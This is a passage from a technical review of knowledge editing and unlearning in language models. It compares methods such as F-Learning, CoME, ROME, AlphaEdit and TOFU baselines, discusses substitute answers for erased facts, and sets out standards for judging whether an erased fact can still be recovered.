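These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues kept only facts that the model already held and cases where such a text could bring back the old answer. Some of the effect may be copying, since every added text contains the old object, but their analysis of the network suggests that copying is not the whole explanation. The added text weakened the new object's signal in the earlier layers. In later layers, particular attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) then added information about the old object. Xie and colleagues traced this information to specific directions in the heads' weight matrices, which ROME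 and MEMIT leave unchanged because they edit only feed-forward weights.

A successful modification can leave traces of the old fact in the weights, so someone's real home address may still be recoverable after an edit replaces it with a false one.

### Training a model to forget first

Some researchers add a separate forgetting step before they teach the new fact. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, call their method F-Learning. Their reasoning is that a model absorbs a new fact more easily if it no longer holds a conflicting one. If θ is the original model's weights, K_old the old facts, K_new the new ones, and FT the operation of fine-tuning, the method has three steps:

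1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the old facts and record how its weights change: Δ_old = FT(θ, K_old) − θ
2. Move the original weights in the opposite direction: θ′ = θ − λΔ_old
3. Fine-tune the result on the new facts: θ\* = FT(θ′, K_new)

The number λ controls how strong the forgetting is. Suppose that training on the old facts moves one weight from 1.00 to 1.40. With λ = 0.3, the forgetting step changes the original weight to 1.00 − 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.88. Ni and colleagues chose λ separately for each model, dataset and version of the method, with values from 0.05 to 3.

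The table compares F-Learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts. The scores are percentages.

| Model and dataset | Exact question, fine-tuning | Exact question, F-Learning | Reworded question, fine-tuning | Reworded question, F-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, zsRE | 81.02 | 84.65 | 74.67 | 81.51 |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 65.99 | 69.53 | 44.08 | 45.56 |
| LLaMA-7B, zsRE | 70.52 | 83.06 | 66.69 | 79.50 |
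| LLaMA-7B, CounterFact | 32.13 | 56.39 | 31.95 | 39.75 |
| BLOOM-7B, zsRE | 44.60 | 44.79 | 43.52 | 43.83 |

The forgetting step helped both Llama models. For BLOOM-7B, it raised locality from 63.74% to 69.26% but had almost no effect on edit success. Llama-2-7B scored 43.70% on the new zsRE facts before it had learned them, so partly correct answers seem to earn some credit. The gains are therefore easier to interpret than the absolute scores.

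The experiment's setup also favoured forgetting. Before editing, Ni and colleagues trained each model on the old facts for three epochs (passes through the data) so that it would hold all of them. Facts a model has just learned this way may be easier to weaken than facts it absorbed from many documents during its original training.

Ni and colleagues warn that the forgetting step in F-Learning makes sense only if the model has learned the old facts, and that otherwise it may damage normal knowledge. In the logic of belief change, the vacuity rule requires that giving up a sentence outside the belief set leaves the set unchanged. Subtracting Δ_old, however, changes the weights whether or not the model held the old facts. An editor using F-Learning therefore has to check first whether the model holds the old facts, and skip the forgetting step for insertions.

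It is also doubtful that the forgetting step removes the old fact. Ni and colleagues show five examples from Llama-2-7B on zsRE. In two of them, the forgetting step replaced the old answer with something unrelated. For example, when asked which university Watts Humphrey attended, the model answered "The Wire". In the other three, the old answer survived in full or in part, yet two of these updates still succeeded, so removing the old answer was not necessary for the update to work. In one of these, the model still placed the lichen family Ramalinaceae in "Ramales" after the forgetting step, and then learned the requested answer, "Lamiinae".

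A variant of the method supports the same conclusion. Ni and colleagues calculated Δ_old with LoRA, which in their setup changes only the attention layers, and then fine-tuned the whole model on the new facts. Llama-2-7B scored 78.73% on CounterFact's exact questions, compared with 69.53% for the standard version. This was their best CounterFact result, although they accept that this form of forgetting does not eliminate old facts stored in the feed-forward layers. They think it disrupts associated patterns in the attention layers instead.

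*CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) retested F-Learning with 10,000 edits at once on GPT-J and Llama 3. On the edited questions, F-Learning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. But MEMIT, which has no forgetting step, did far better in most of them, so the choice of editing method mattered much more than whether the model forgot first. With GPT-J on CounterFact, MEMIT scored 98.9%, F-Learning 30.5% and fine-tuning 29.0%.

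*Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs* (2025) reports a clearer benefit for locality. It uses IA³, which learns small multipliers for a model's internal states and leaves the original weights frozen. The model answered 72% of the control questions correctly when training suppressed the old fact before teaching the new one, compared with about 40% when IA³ taught the new fact directly. The paper classes its method as "soft" suppression, along with methods that steer a model toward "I don't know".

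Even a perfect forgetting step would be suitable only for correcting errors. When the world changes, the model should keep the old fact and record when it stopped being true. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that removing outdated facts can discard information that is still useful about the past.

### Whether the order of the steps matters

In a database, deleting the old row and inserting the new one gives the same table in either order. In the logic of belief change, the order matters. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of that field, explains that contracting first, which means removing the negation of p before adding p, ensures that the revised set is consistent. If an agent adds p while still believing its negation, the set contains a contradiction. This implies every sentence, so the set no longer distinguishes what the agent believed before from what it did not.

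A language model can hold two conflicting answers without this kind of collapse, but its weights after one step are the starting point for the next. If an editor first weakens an old fact, the fine-tuning on the new fact begins from different weights and may end with different side effects. Jung and colleagues argue that the gap between forgetting and learning can distort other knowledge, so their method, CoME, carries out both at once. CoME adjusts z, MEMIT's target for the model's internal state, before MEMIT writes the edit into the weights:

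z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

The vector δ′ is the change that would push the model toward the old object, and δ″ is the part of δ′ that also appears in the change toward the new object. Jung and colleagues keep δ″ because they assume it carries general language ability. They set α to 0.1 and apply the subtraction only to the 20% of entries where it is largest.

For 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, CoME raised MEMIT's score on reworded questions from 88.6% to 91.1%, while locality fell from 73.7% to 73.2%. Without the 20% limit, the score on reworded questions rose to 94.4% and locality fell to 68.9%. Removing more of the old fact thus improved the edit but disturbed unrelated facts more. On Llama 3 and zsRE, adding CoME to MEMIT lowered edit success from 65.5% to 64.5%. These results do not show whether combining the steps is better than separating them, because CoME builds on MEMIT while F-Learning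 uses fine-tuning.

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) tested order more directly by applying knowledge editing and unlearning in both orders and measuring how much the editing scores changed. The effect of order varied greatly between unlearning methods and was smallest for RMU. However, the edited facts and the unlearned material were about different subjects. The two steps are more likely to interfere when an editor erases and inserts objects for the same subject and relation.

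Later edits can also partly undo an erasure. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), the researchers erased a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B, a small model, and then erased two unrelated concepts. The fact's negative log-probability, which is higher when the model gives the fact a lower probability, rose from 0.05 to 8.91 after the first erasure, then fell to 5.21 and 4.85 after the next two. The fact was still much less probable than at the start. The paper concludes that editors need to retest an erased fact after every later edit, which would include inserting its replacement.

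## Erasure as an edit with a substitute answer

An editing method can remove a fact only by writing something else in its place. ROME searches for an internal vector that makes a chosen new object probable, so the editor has to choose that object first. MEMIT and AlphaEdit also calculate their updates from the output a layer should give. A request to erase someone's address specifies which answer to remove, but not what the model should output instead.

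Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this gap as two conditions in *Editing as Unlearning*. For a question x within the scope of the request, an edit requires f′(x) = o′, where o′ is the new object. Removal requires only f′(x) ≠ o, where o is the old object, so any other answer is acceptable. To treat removal as an edit, they use a refusal such as "I don't know" as o′ and pass the request to an ordinary editing method. The refusal is a substitute answer, meaning text that a model learns to give in place of an erased fact. Other substitutes produce quite different models.

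### Where the probability goes

Suppose someone asks a model where a private person lives. The model answers "Leeds" with probability 0.70, "York" with 0.10, "Hull" with 0.05 and "I don't know" with 0.05, and all other answers share 0.10. If she moves to York, a request to update her address is a modification, and York should become by far the most probable answer. If she asks the operator to remove her address, the request requires only that the probability of "Leeds" fall. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so other answers must gain whatever "Leeds" loses. The table shows some possibilities, with invented figures.

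| Answer | Before | Modification to York | Refusal | Wrong city | Proportional spread | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| York | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Hull | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Other answers | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

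**A refusal** moves the whole 0.70 to "I don't know". The model then makes no false statement about her, but the refusal may attract attention.

**A wrong city** gives the model an ordinary-looking but false answer. The editing method handles this like any other modification, but the person asking gets misinformation about a real person, which could send an unwelcome visitor to a stranger's home in Hull.

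**A proportional spread** divides each remaining probability by 0.30, the total left after removing Leeds, so York rises from 0.10 to 0.33. This adds no new claim about her, but it keeps the ratios between the other answers, and those ratios may reflect what the model learned about her. York and Hull, which are in Yorkshire like Leeds, now have half the probability between them, so the model's output still reveals the region.

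A **reference model** is one trained without the material about her. It still answers "Leeds" 12% of the time because Leeds is a large city. An edited model that matches it would give the correct answer just as often. This is consistent with successful erasure, because a model with no information about her has no reason to rule out Leeds. If the edit reduced the probability of "Leeds" to zero, anyone able to read the probabilities might infer that she lives there.

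The reference model therefore gives the most defensible target, but nobody has one for a real address, because building it would mean retraining from scratch. The other columns need only the existing model.

### What a refusal can reveal

A refusal protects the address only if it looks ordinary. If the model guesses a city for most private people but refuses for this woman, someone who asks about several people will notice the exception and can infer that an operator removed something about her. The refusal wouldn't stand out if the model refused just as often for every private person it had no information about.

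The question can be as sensitive as the answer. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, give the example of a clinical assistant trained to suppress a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses only when someone asks about that patient and that treatment, the refusal discloses the link. A legal assistant could similarly disclose that one company plans to buy another.

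Au and colleagues tested three model families on three benchmarks, after using three methods that suppress the original answers. In every setting with a single target, they identified the forgotten person or pair of entities from the model's text alone. They also reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions on average, depending on the benchmark, although roughly a third or more of the questions they recovered were not in the forget set. More thorough suppression did not hide the removal. On one benchmark, a method left no overlap between the model's answers and the original ones, but they still reconstructed 96% of the questions. The benchmarks use synthetic material with uniform questions, which probably makes exceptions easier to spot than they would be in a deployed assistant.

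Two other studies found that removal leaves detectable traces. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 258 models and identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to recognise models that had undergone unlearning. It was over 90% accurate even on questions unrelated to the removed material, and larger models were easier to recognise. A good substitute answer therefore has to resemble the model's answers about comparable subjects it never learned about, and changing the wording of one reply may not be enough.

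### The same methods on all three operations

KnowEdit, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests eight methods for insertion, modification and erasure on one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, released in 2023. The erasure set has 80 test questions about private details. One is about John Smith's address, and the model should stop answering "1234 Oak Street". Edit success is the share of questions to which the model answers "I don't know." Zhang and colleagues measure locality on separate questions whose answers should not change.

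The table shows edit success and locality in per cent. The modification columns use false facts about popular subjects. FT-L and FT-M both fine-tune a single feed-forward layer, but only FT-M uses the usual training objective. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA, and ICE puts the new fact in the prompt.

| Method | Insertion, success | Insertion, locality | Modification, success | Modification, locality | Erasure, success | Erasure, locality |
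|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.68 | 100.00 | 99.99 | 98.96 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| ICE | 60.74 | 33.34 | 69.83 | 32.38 | 72.50 | 56.58 |
| AdaLoRA | 100.00 | 56.42 | 100.00 | 70.31 | 2.50 | 65.50 |
| MEND | 95.75 | 94.76 | 80.03 | 94.38 | 0.00 | 5.29 |
| ROME | 97.18 | 54.77 | 98.57 | 51.97 | 85.00 | 50.31 |
| MEMIT | 97.05 | 52.15 | 98.05 | 46.62 | 48.75 | 67.47 |
| FT-L | 55.75 | 43.70 | 45.15 | 50.48 | 0.00 | 14.78 |
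| FT-M | 100.00 | 64.33 | 100.00 | 76.76 | 75.00 | 47.07 |

SERAC is nearly perfect on insertion and modification but scores zero on erasure. Its erasure locality is 100%, as an unedited model's would be, so it may have changed nothing. MEND also scores zero on erasure, but it changed nearly all the answers that should have stayed the same. ROME has the highest erasure score, 85.00%, with locality of 50.31%. Its locality is about as low on insertion and modification, so the low locality is not specific to erasure.

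The zeros are hard to interpret because the scoring accepts only one substitute. In the Leeds example, the wrong city and the proportional spread would both count as failures, although neither model would answer "Leeds". SERAC's score therefore does not show that the model kept giving out addresses. Even with ROME's 85% score, someone may still be able to recover the addresses. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the effect of editing methods on the facts they target as "behavioral suppression".

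The erasure set is also small. Each question is worth 1.25 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval around ROME's score runs from about 76% to 91%, so its lead over FT-M is uncertain. The revised table also does not match the discussion beside it. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results after fixing errors in their code for ROME and MEMIT, but they still write that ROME reaches 90% with 55.61% locality. They also write that the other methods cannot erase the facts, although ICE and FT-M reach 72.5% and 75% in the table.

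Llama 2 may have seen some of the inserted facts in training, because they entered Wikidata after July 2022 and Meta released the model in July 2023. For those facts, a high insertion score partly reflects what the model had already learned. The three operations also use different kinds of question, so the operation may not be the only cause of a method's fall from 98.68% to zero.

### TOFU and its reference model

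A test can avoid favouring one substitute answer by comparing the model with a reference model. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made this practical by using invented people. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, 4,000 in all, and fine-tuned models on them. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's average overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, which runs from 0 to 1. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set covers the rest. The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the retain set, so it has never seen the authors in the forget set.

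Maini and colleagues wanted a measure that would still work if a model simply declined to answer. They therefore compare the probabilities of prepared answers instead of reading what the model writes. For each question q, the truth ratio is:

R = average over wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ÷ P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and |ã| is its length in tokens. The exponents keep long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording used in training.

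In the Leeds example, the wrong answers could be York and Hull. Before the erasure, their average probability is 0.075, and R is 0.075 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.11. For the reference model, R is 0.045 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.38. If an erasure pushed Leeds down to 0.01 and left York and Hull unchanged, R would be 7.5. The model would then be much further from the reference model than before the erasure.

*Forget quality* compares the unlearned model with the reference model across the whole forget set. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of R. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable difference. *Model utility* measures how well the unlearned model still performs outside the forget set. It is the harmonic mean of nine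 scores covering the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge, so one score near zero makes the whole figure low.

A p-value depends on the number of questions, so scores for forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. By the usual approximation, p falls below 0.05 at a gap of about 0.30 for a forget set of 40 questions, but at a gap of only about 0.10 for a set of 400. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also depends heavily on which wording of the correct answer the tester uses. The test is still used, for example in *TULIP* (2026).

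### Gradient ascent and its relatives

Maini and colleagues tested four simple unlearning methods. In the formulas, L(F) is the average training loss on the forget set, which is high when the model gives the answers in that set a low probability. L(R) is the loss on the retain set.

| Method | Quantity that training minimises |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(F) |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) |
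| KL minimisation | −L(F) + divergence from the original model's predictions on the retain set |
| Preference optimisation | L(F with refusals as answers) + L(R) |

Gradient ascent uses no substitute answer. It reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes steadily less likely to give the old answer. But it has no natural stopping point, because the loss grows without limit as the old answer's probability falls. The loss on "Leeds" is 0.36 when its probability is 0.70 and 4.6 when its probability is 0.01.

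Gradient ascent produces a substitute answer, although nobody chooses it. If training could adjust each answer's score directly, one step of size 1 would lower the probability of Leeds from 0.70 to about 0.6 and raise that of York from 0.10 to 0.13. Among the other answers, those that were already most probable gain the most. In a real model, the same weights produce all of its text, so continued ascent damages the model's language. After two passes of KL minimisation, which includes the ascent term, Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase that ended "running running running".

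Preference optimisation uses an explicit substitute answer, chosen from 100 versions of "I do not know the answer". It is named after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable, so their version only fine-tunes the model on refusals and the answers it should retain.

None of the four methods worked well on Llama-2-7B or the smaller Phi-1.5. When the forget set covered two authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, even with twice the usual training. With ten authors, some models scored high on forget quality but had lost much of their utility. Damage was greatest close to the removed material. Using gradient difference to remove ten authors from Llama-2-7B reduced accuracy most on the retained authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts.

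### Dummy, incorrect and avoidant answers

Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used TOFU to test how the choice of substitute affects editing methods. They took Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on all the authors and edited its answers to every question about 20 of them, 400 in all. They tried three substitutes:

- *Dummy*: the single word "dummy", which earlier work had found more effective than "I don't know" with ROME.
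- *Incorrect*: one of the wrong answers that TOFU supplies, such as a different genre for an author's books.
- *Avoidant*: a reply written by GPT-4 that professes ignorance about the author and offers a fact about someone else, such as Agatha Christie.

The table compares the results with those of the four unlearning baselines, using models released with TOFU for the baselines. The last column gives the ROUGE overlap between the model's answers on the forget set and the original answers.

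| Method | Substitute | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap with the old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | None | 1 | 0.614 | 0.408 |
| ROME | Dummy | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.041 |
| ROME | Incorrect | No score | No score | 0.099 |
| ROME | Avoidant | No score | No score | 0.036 |
| WISE | Dummy | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.610 | 0.965 |
| WISE | Incorrect | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.603 | 0.982 |
| WISE | Avoidant | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.612 | 0.986 |
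| IKE | Dummy | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.338 | 0.466 |
| IKE | Incorrect | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| IKE | Avoidant | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.452 | 0.383 |
| Gradient ascent | None | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Gradient difference | None | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.589 | 0.002 |
| KL minimisation | None | 5 × 10⁻³³ | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Preference optimisation | Refusal | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.538 | 0.053 |

The reference model reproduces about 41% of the wording of answers it never saw, probably because a full-sentence answer repeats much of the question and some guesses are right. This figure corresponds to the 12% for Leeds. After gradient ascent, a model reproduces almost none of the wording, and the test easily distinguishes it from the reference model.

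Only two of the edited models passed the 0.05 threshold, and neither result is as good as it looks. After the ROME edits, the model answered questions with strings like "dummy dummy dummy", and its utility fell to a quarter of the reference model's. It could still pass because the truth ratio compares the probabilities of prepared answers and does not depend on what the model writes.

IKE passed the test when the substitutes were incorrect answers, but the truth ratio uses the same kind of prepared wrong answers, so each edit directly raised a quantity that the test measures. The original facts also return as soon as the operator removes IKE's prompt.

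The model edited with WISE kept its utility because, in the implementation Hossain and Kagal used, the edits had no effect when the model generated text. When asked about an author in the forget set, the model gave its original answer in full.

After ROME edits with the incorrect and avoidant answers, the model produced gibberish. ROME had to make 400 edits, and it performs badly over long sequences of edits. The dummy edits all shared one short target, which may be why they did less damage. Changing the learning rate and another setting did not repair the model. These results show that the effect of a substitute depends strongly on the method, but they don't identify a substitute that works well in general.

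### Pretrained facts and fine-tuned facts

A model learns about TOFU's invented authors through brief fine-tuning, whereas it usually learns a real person's address during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large text collection. Li and colleagues compared the two cases. For pretrained facts, they used TOFU's 217 questions about real authors and the world and erased the answers to 40. For fine-tuned facts, they used PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts. They trained the models to answer all 400 correctly, then erased the answers to 20.

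They compared five editing methods with four unlearning baselines, using refusals as the target for the editing methods. Their fourth baseline is called DPO, but the formula they give is that of TOFU's preference optimisation, so it also trains on a substitute answer.

They combined forgetting and retention into one score:

Score = 1 − ROUGE on the forget set + ROUGE on the retain set

A perfect score is 2. A score near 1 can mean that the model forgot nothing or that it lost everything. The table applies this formula to their results.

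| Method | Llama 2, pretrained | Llama 2, fine-tuned | Mistral, pretrained | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| KL minimisation | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.68 | 1.40 | 1.06 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| MEMIT | 0.99 | 1.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GRACE | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
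| WISE | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.07 |

With Llama 2, AlphaEdit and WISE beat every baseline on pretrained facts, but gradient ascent, gradient difference and DPO beat both on fine-tuned facts. Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods are strong baselines for unlearning, especially for pretrained knowledge. This conclusion holds less well for Mistral, where gradient difference had the best score on pretrained facts. Of the four methods they tested on pretrained facts with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit again had the best score, 1.33.

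Li and colleagues suggest that the ranking changes because models may store pretrained and fine-tuned facts differently, and because editing methods were designed for pretrained facts. They did not test this explanation, and simpler ones are possible given their set-up.

The sample of facts that AlphaEdit protects resembles the real-world questions but not the invented contracts. In an additional test, Li and colleagues removed 40 contract questions from Llama 2 with AlphaEdit. Overlap with the correct answers fell to 0.01 on the remaining contracts but only from 0.82 to 0.73 on real-world facts. DPO showed the same pattern, so the close similarity between contract questions probably matters too.

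Gradient difference, KL minimisation and DPO also train on retained examples, which the editing methods do not use. On PISTOL, they train on some contract questions while removing others. Li and colleagues acknowledge that needing a retain set makes the comparison uneven. They also took the baselines' learning rates from the work that introduced PISTOL, so the settings were better suited to the fine-tuned facts.

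The number of facts removed also differed, but that does not explain the change in ranking. With 40 facts removed from Llama 2 in both cases, AlphaEdit scored 1.61 on pretrained facts and 1.01 on fine-tuned ones, while gradient difference scored 1.32 and 1.58. The number of facts does affect how far the baselines can be trusted. When the number of contract questions rose from 20 to 40, DPO's score fell from 1.68 to 1.01 and gradient ascent's from 1.53 to 1.02.

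Rewording the questions brought back some of the original answers. On Llama 2's pretrained facts, the overlap with those answers rose from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit, from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE and from 0.36 to 0.52 for DPO.

Many erased facts can share the same refusal, whereas each modification needs its own new object. Li and colleagues therefore joined several questions into one and edited the combined text toward a single refusal. With 80 facts merged five at a time, ROME needed only 16 edits. ROME scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632, close to AlphaEdit's 1.636, although ROME and MEMIT had both ruined the model when they edited the questions separately.

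### Choosing the wording

Editing a model to give a generic refusal sometimes made it produce poor text. AlphaEdit, for example, made the model forget the answer but produce strange tokens in its place. Li and colleagues had the model write a separate refusal for each question before the edit, such as an apology for not knowing who wrote Harry Potter. Twenty volunteers then rated the replies in which the fact seemed to be gone, judging how trustworthy they were and how well they fitted the question. The tailored refusals fitted better for both AlphaEdit and WISE. Trustworthiness rose for AlphaEdit and fell slightly for WISE. A refusal that repeats the subject's name is more helpful to the user, but it also stands out more unless the model replies the same way about subjects it never knew.

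Small changes in the wording of a refusal seem to matter less. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method called JensUn that trains a model to answer "No idea". Replacing this with "Don't know that" also removed the target facts completely. The refusals spread slightly to neighbouring topics, where 4.2% of 4,000 answers were refusals or broken repetitions of refusal words. The rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for topics near the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

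For models that reason before answering, the refusal must also fit the reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) compared a flat refusal inside the reasoning with reasoning that leads plausibly to uncertainty. The plausible reasoning scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.48 for the flat refusal.

Plausible false answers may do less damage to the model than refusals. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) trained models toward several plausible invented answers and away from the original one. This reduced utility less than generic refusals did, perhaps because the invented answers resembled what the model would normally write. Teaching the alternatives without also suppressing the original answer was not enough to erase it. As with the wrong city, the drawback is that when the question concerns a real person,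 the model learns to state falsehoods about them.

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the end-of-text token as the substitute answer, so that the model stops instead of answering. It also requires the edited layer's output to have no component in the direction of its old output. A standard editing method only moves the output toward a target, which may still lie partly in the old direction. For small batches, *ZeroUnlearn* blocks that direction for every input to the layer, so each erased fact uses up a little of the layer's capacity.

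For larger batches, they use a variant trained by gradient descent, which they tested on Llama 3.2 3B with 1,000 facts from CounterFact. *Old answer* is the average probability of the original answer, and *neighbours* is accuracy on related facts that should stay. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Method | Old answer (%) | Old answer, reworded question (%) | Neighbours (%) | Perplexity |
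|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Above 1,000 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 |

ZeroUnlearn suppressed the old answers more completely than AlphaEdit but did more damage to neighbouring facts. This result did not carry over to zsRE, where the old answer's probability fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%, compared with 27.7% for AlphaEdit. Lin and colleagues did not test whether users would notice the missing answer, but it would be easy to spot in a model that answers every other question.

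## Whether an erased fact is gone

A tester can show that an insertion or a modification worked by asking about the fact and getting the requested answer. Showing that an erasure worked is harder, because the tester has to rule out every way of getting the old answer back. Those ways include wordings that nobody has tried, inspection of the model's internal states, and brief further training. Let A be the set of all of them, and let a(θ′) be the answer that one of them, a, gets from the edited model θ′. If o\* is the requested object and o the erased one, the asymmetry in its simplest form is:

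Insertion or modification succeeds if a(θ′) = o\* for some a in A.

Erasure succeeds only if a(θ′) ≠ o for every a in A.

The condition for insertion and modification is too weak a test for erasure. An operator who updates Messi's club wants more than one wording to produce "Inter Miami", and the edit rule of Salehoof and colleagues requires the new answer for every prompt within the edit's scope. But those prompts are only ordinary questions, and testers tolerate a few failures because most users don't look for a wording that fails. Someone who wants an erased address will look for a wording that reveals it.

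Suppose each wording of a question has a 5% chance of bringing out the old answer, independently of the others. A user who asks once about Messi's club gets the new answer 95% of the time, which most operators would accept. A person who asks about an erased address in twenty different wordings has a 64% chance of seeing the address at least once. Testers can therefore judge an insertion by its average result across wordings, but they have to judge an erasure by the worst result from any wording.

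Some modifications need a stricter test than an average score. If an editor corrects a drug dose, the old dose should not return under any ordinary wording, because a patient could act on it. But a researcher who recovers the old dose from the weights does no harm, so the test need not cover inspection or retraining.

### How much effort to allow

The condition for erasure is too strict as written, because a person could guess "Leeds" without a model, and anyone who already knows an address can train a model to repeat it. A usable standard has to limit the effort allowed for recovering a fact and account for lucky guesses.

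Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, count an erasure as failed if the old answer appears among a fixed number B of candidates that someone draws from the model. That person might check each candidate in turn, as a thief tries passwords, or act on all of them, for example by harassing someone at several possible email addresses. The person who asked for the removal could also object that a phone number on a list of ten candidates is hardly private.

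Counting candidates alone would treat lucky guesses as leaks, since a list of twenty British cities will probably include Leeds. Comparison with a reference model corrects for this. For every method of drawing candidates that stays within a fixed budget of computing and data, the standard becomes:

P(o is among B candidates from the erased model) ≤ P(o is among B candidates from the reference model) + ε

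Here ε is a small tolerance. The budget should depend on what a leak would cost and on who can get at the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal without any limit on effort. Let Y be the true answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after removal. The information is gone if and only if the mutual information between them is zero:

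I(U(θ), Y) = 0

A fact is gone from a model if the weights give no clue to it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If that fact has been erased, the weights should look the same as they would if the true year had been 1949, apart from random variation in training. This definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, and nobody can calculate how much a real model's weights reveal about a fact. Testers therefore try to recover the fact, and a single success shows that it survived. Failed attempts, however many, do not prove that it is gone, because another method might recover it.

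### Reworded questions

The weakest test is to reword the question. Patil and colleagues took 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J held and used ROME to replace each answer with the word "dummy". The edits achieved 99.6% of the largest possible rise in the probability of "dummy", the usual measure of success. But when the researchers reworded the questions automatically and collected 20 candidate answers to each, the old answer was among them for 29% of the facts. Some of these matches may be luck, because many CounterFact answers are common words such as the names of countries.

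Including rewordings in the edit helped only when the test used exactly those wordings. Otherwise, the recovery rate stayed at 29%. More aggressive edits lowered the rate but also reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points.

Newer models and methods have the same weakness. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six editing and unlearning methods on five models and found that 38.6% of alternative input forms of the same question brought back the original answer. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language also does not necessarily carry over to others.

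An unlearned model can match a reference model on the original questions and still have such gaps. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, prove that an unlearned model can be statistically close to a retrained one yet differ from it on slightly altered inputs. Their experiments used image classifiers, not language models. For over 7% of the erased images, the unlearned model still recognised slightly altered versions that a retrained model did not.

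### Inference from the facts that remain

An erased fact may follow from others that the model still holds. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the invented fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. A model that has lost this fact may still hold that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Wu and colleagues call the erasure of a fact k *deep* if k does not follow from what is left:

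k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

K is the set of facts the model held, U is the set the method removed, R is a set of inference rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. In the example, removing either the fact about the marriage or the one about Wyatt's father would break the inference, so the editor has to choose which of two unobjectionable facts to give up. When modifying a fact, the editor has to update the facts that follow from it rather than those that lead to it.

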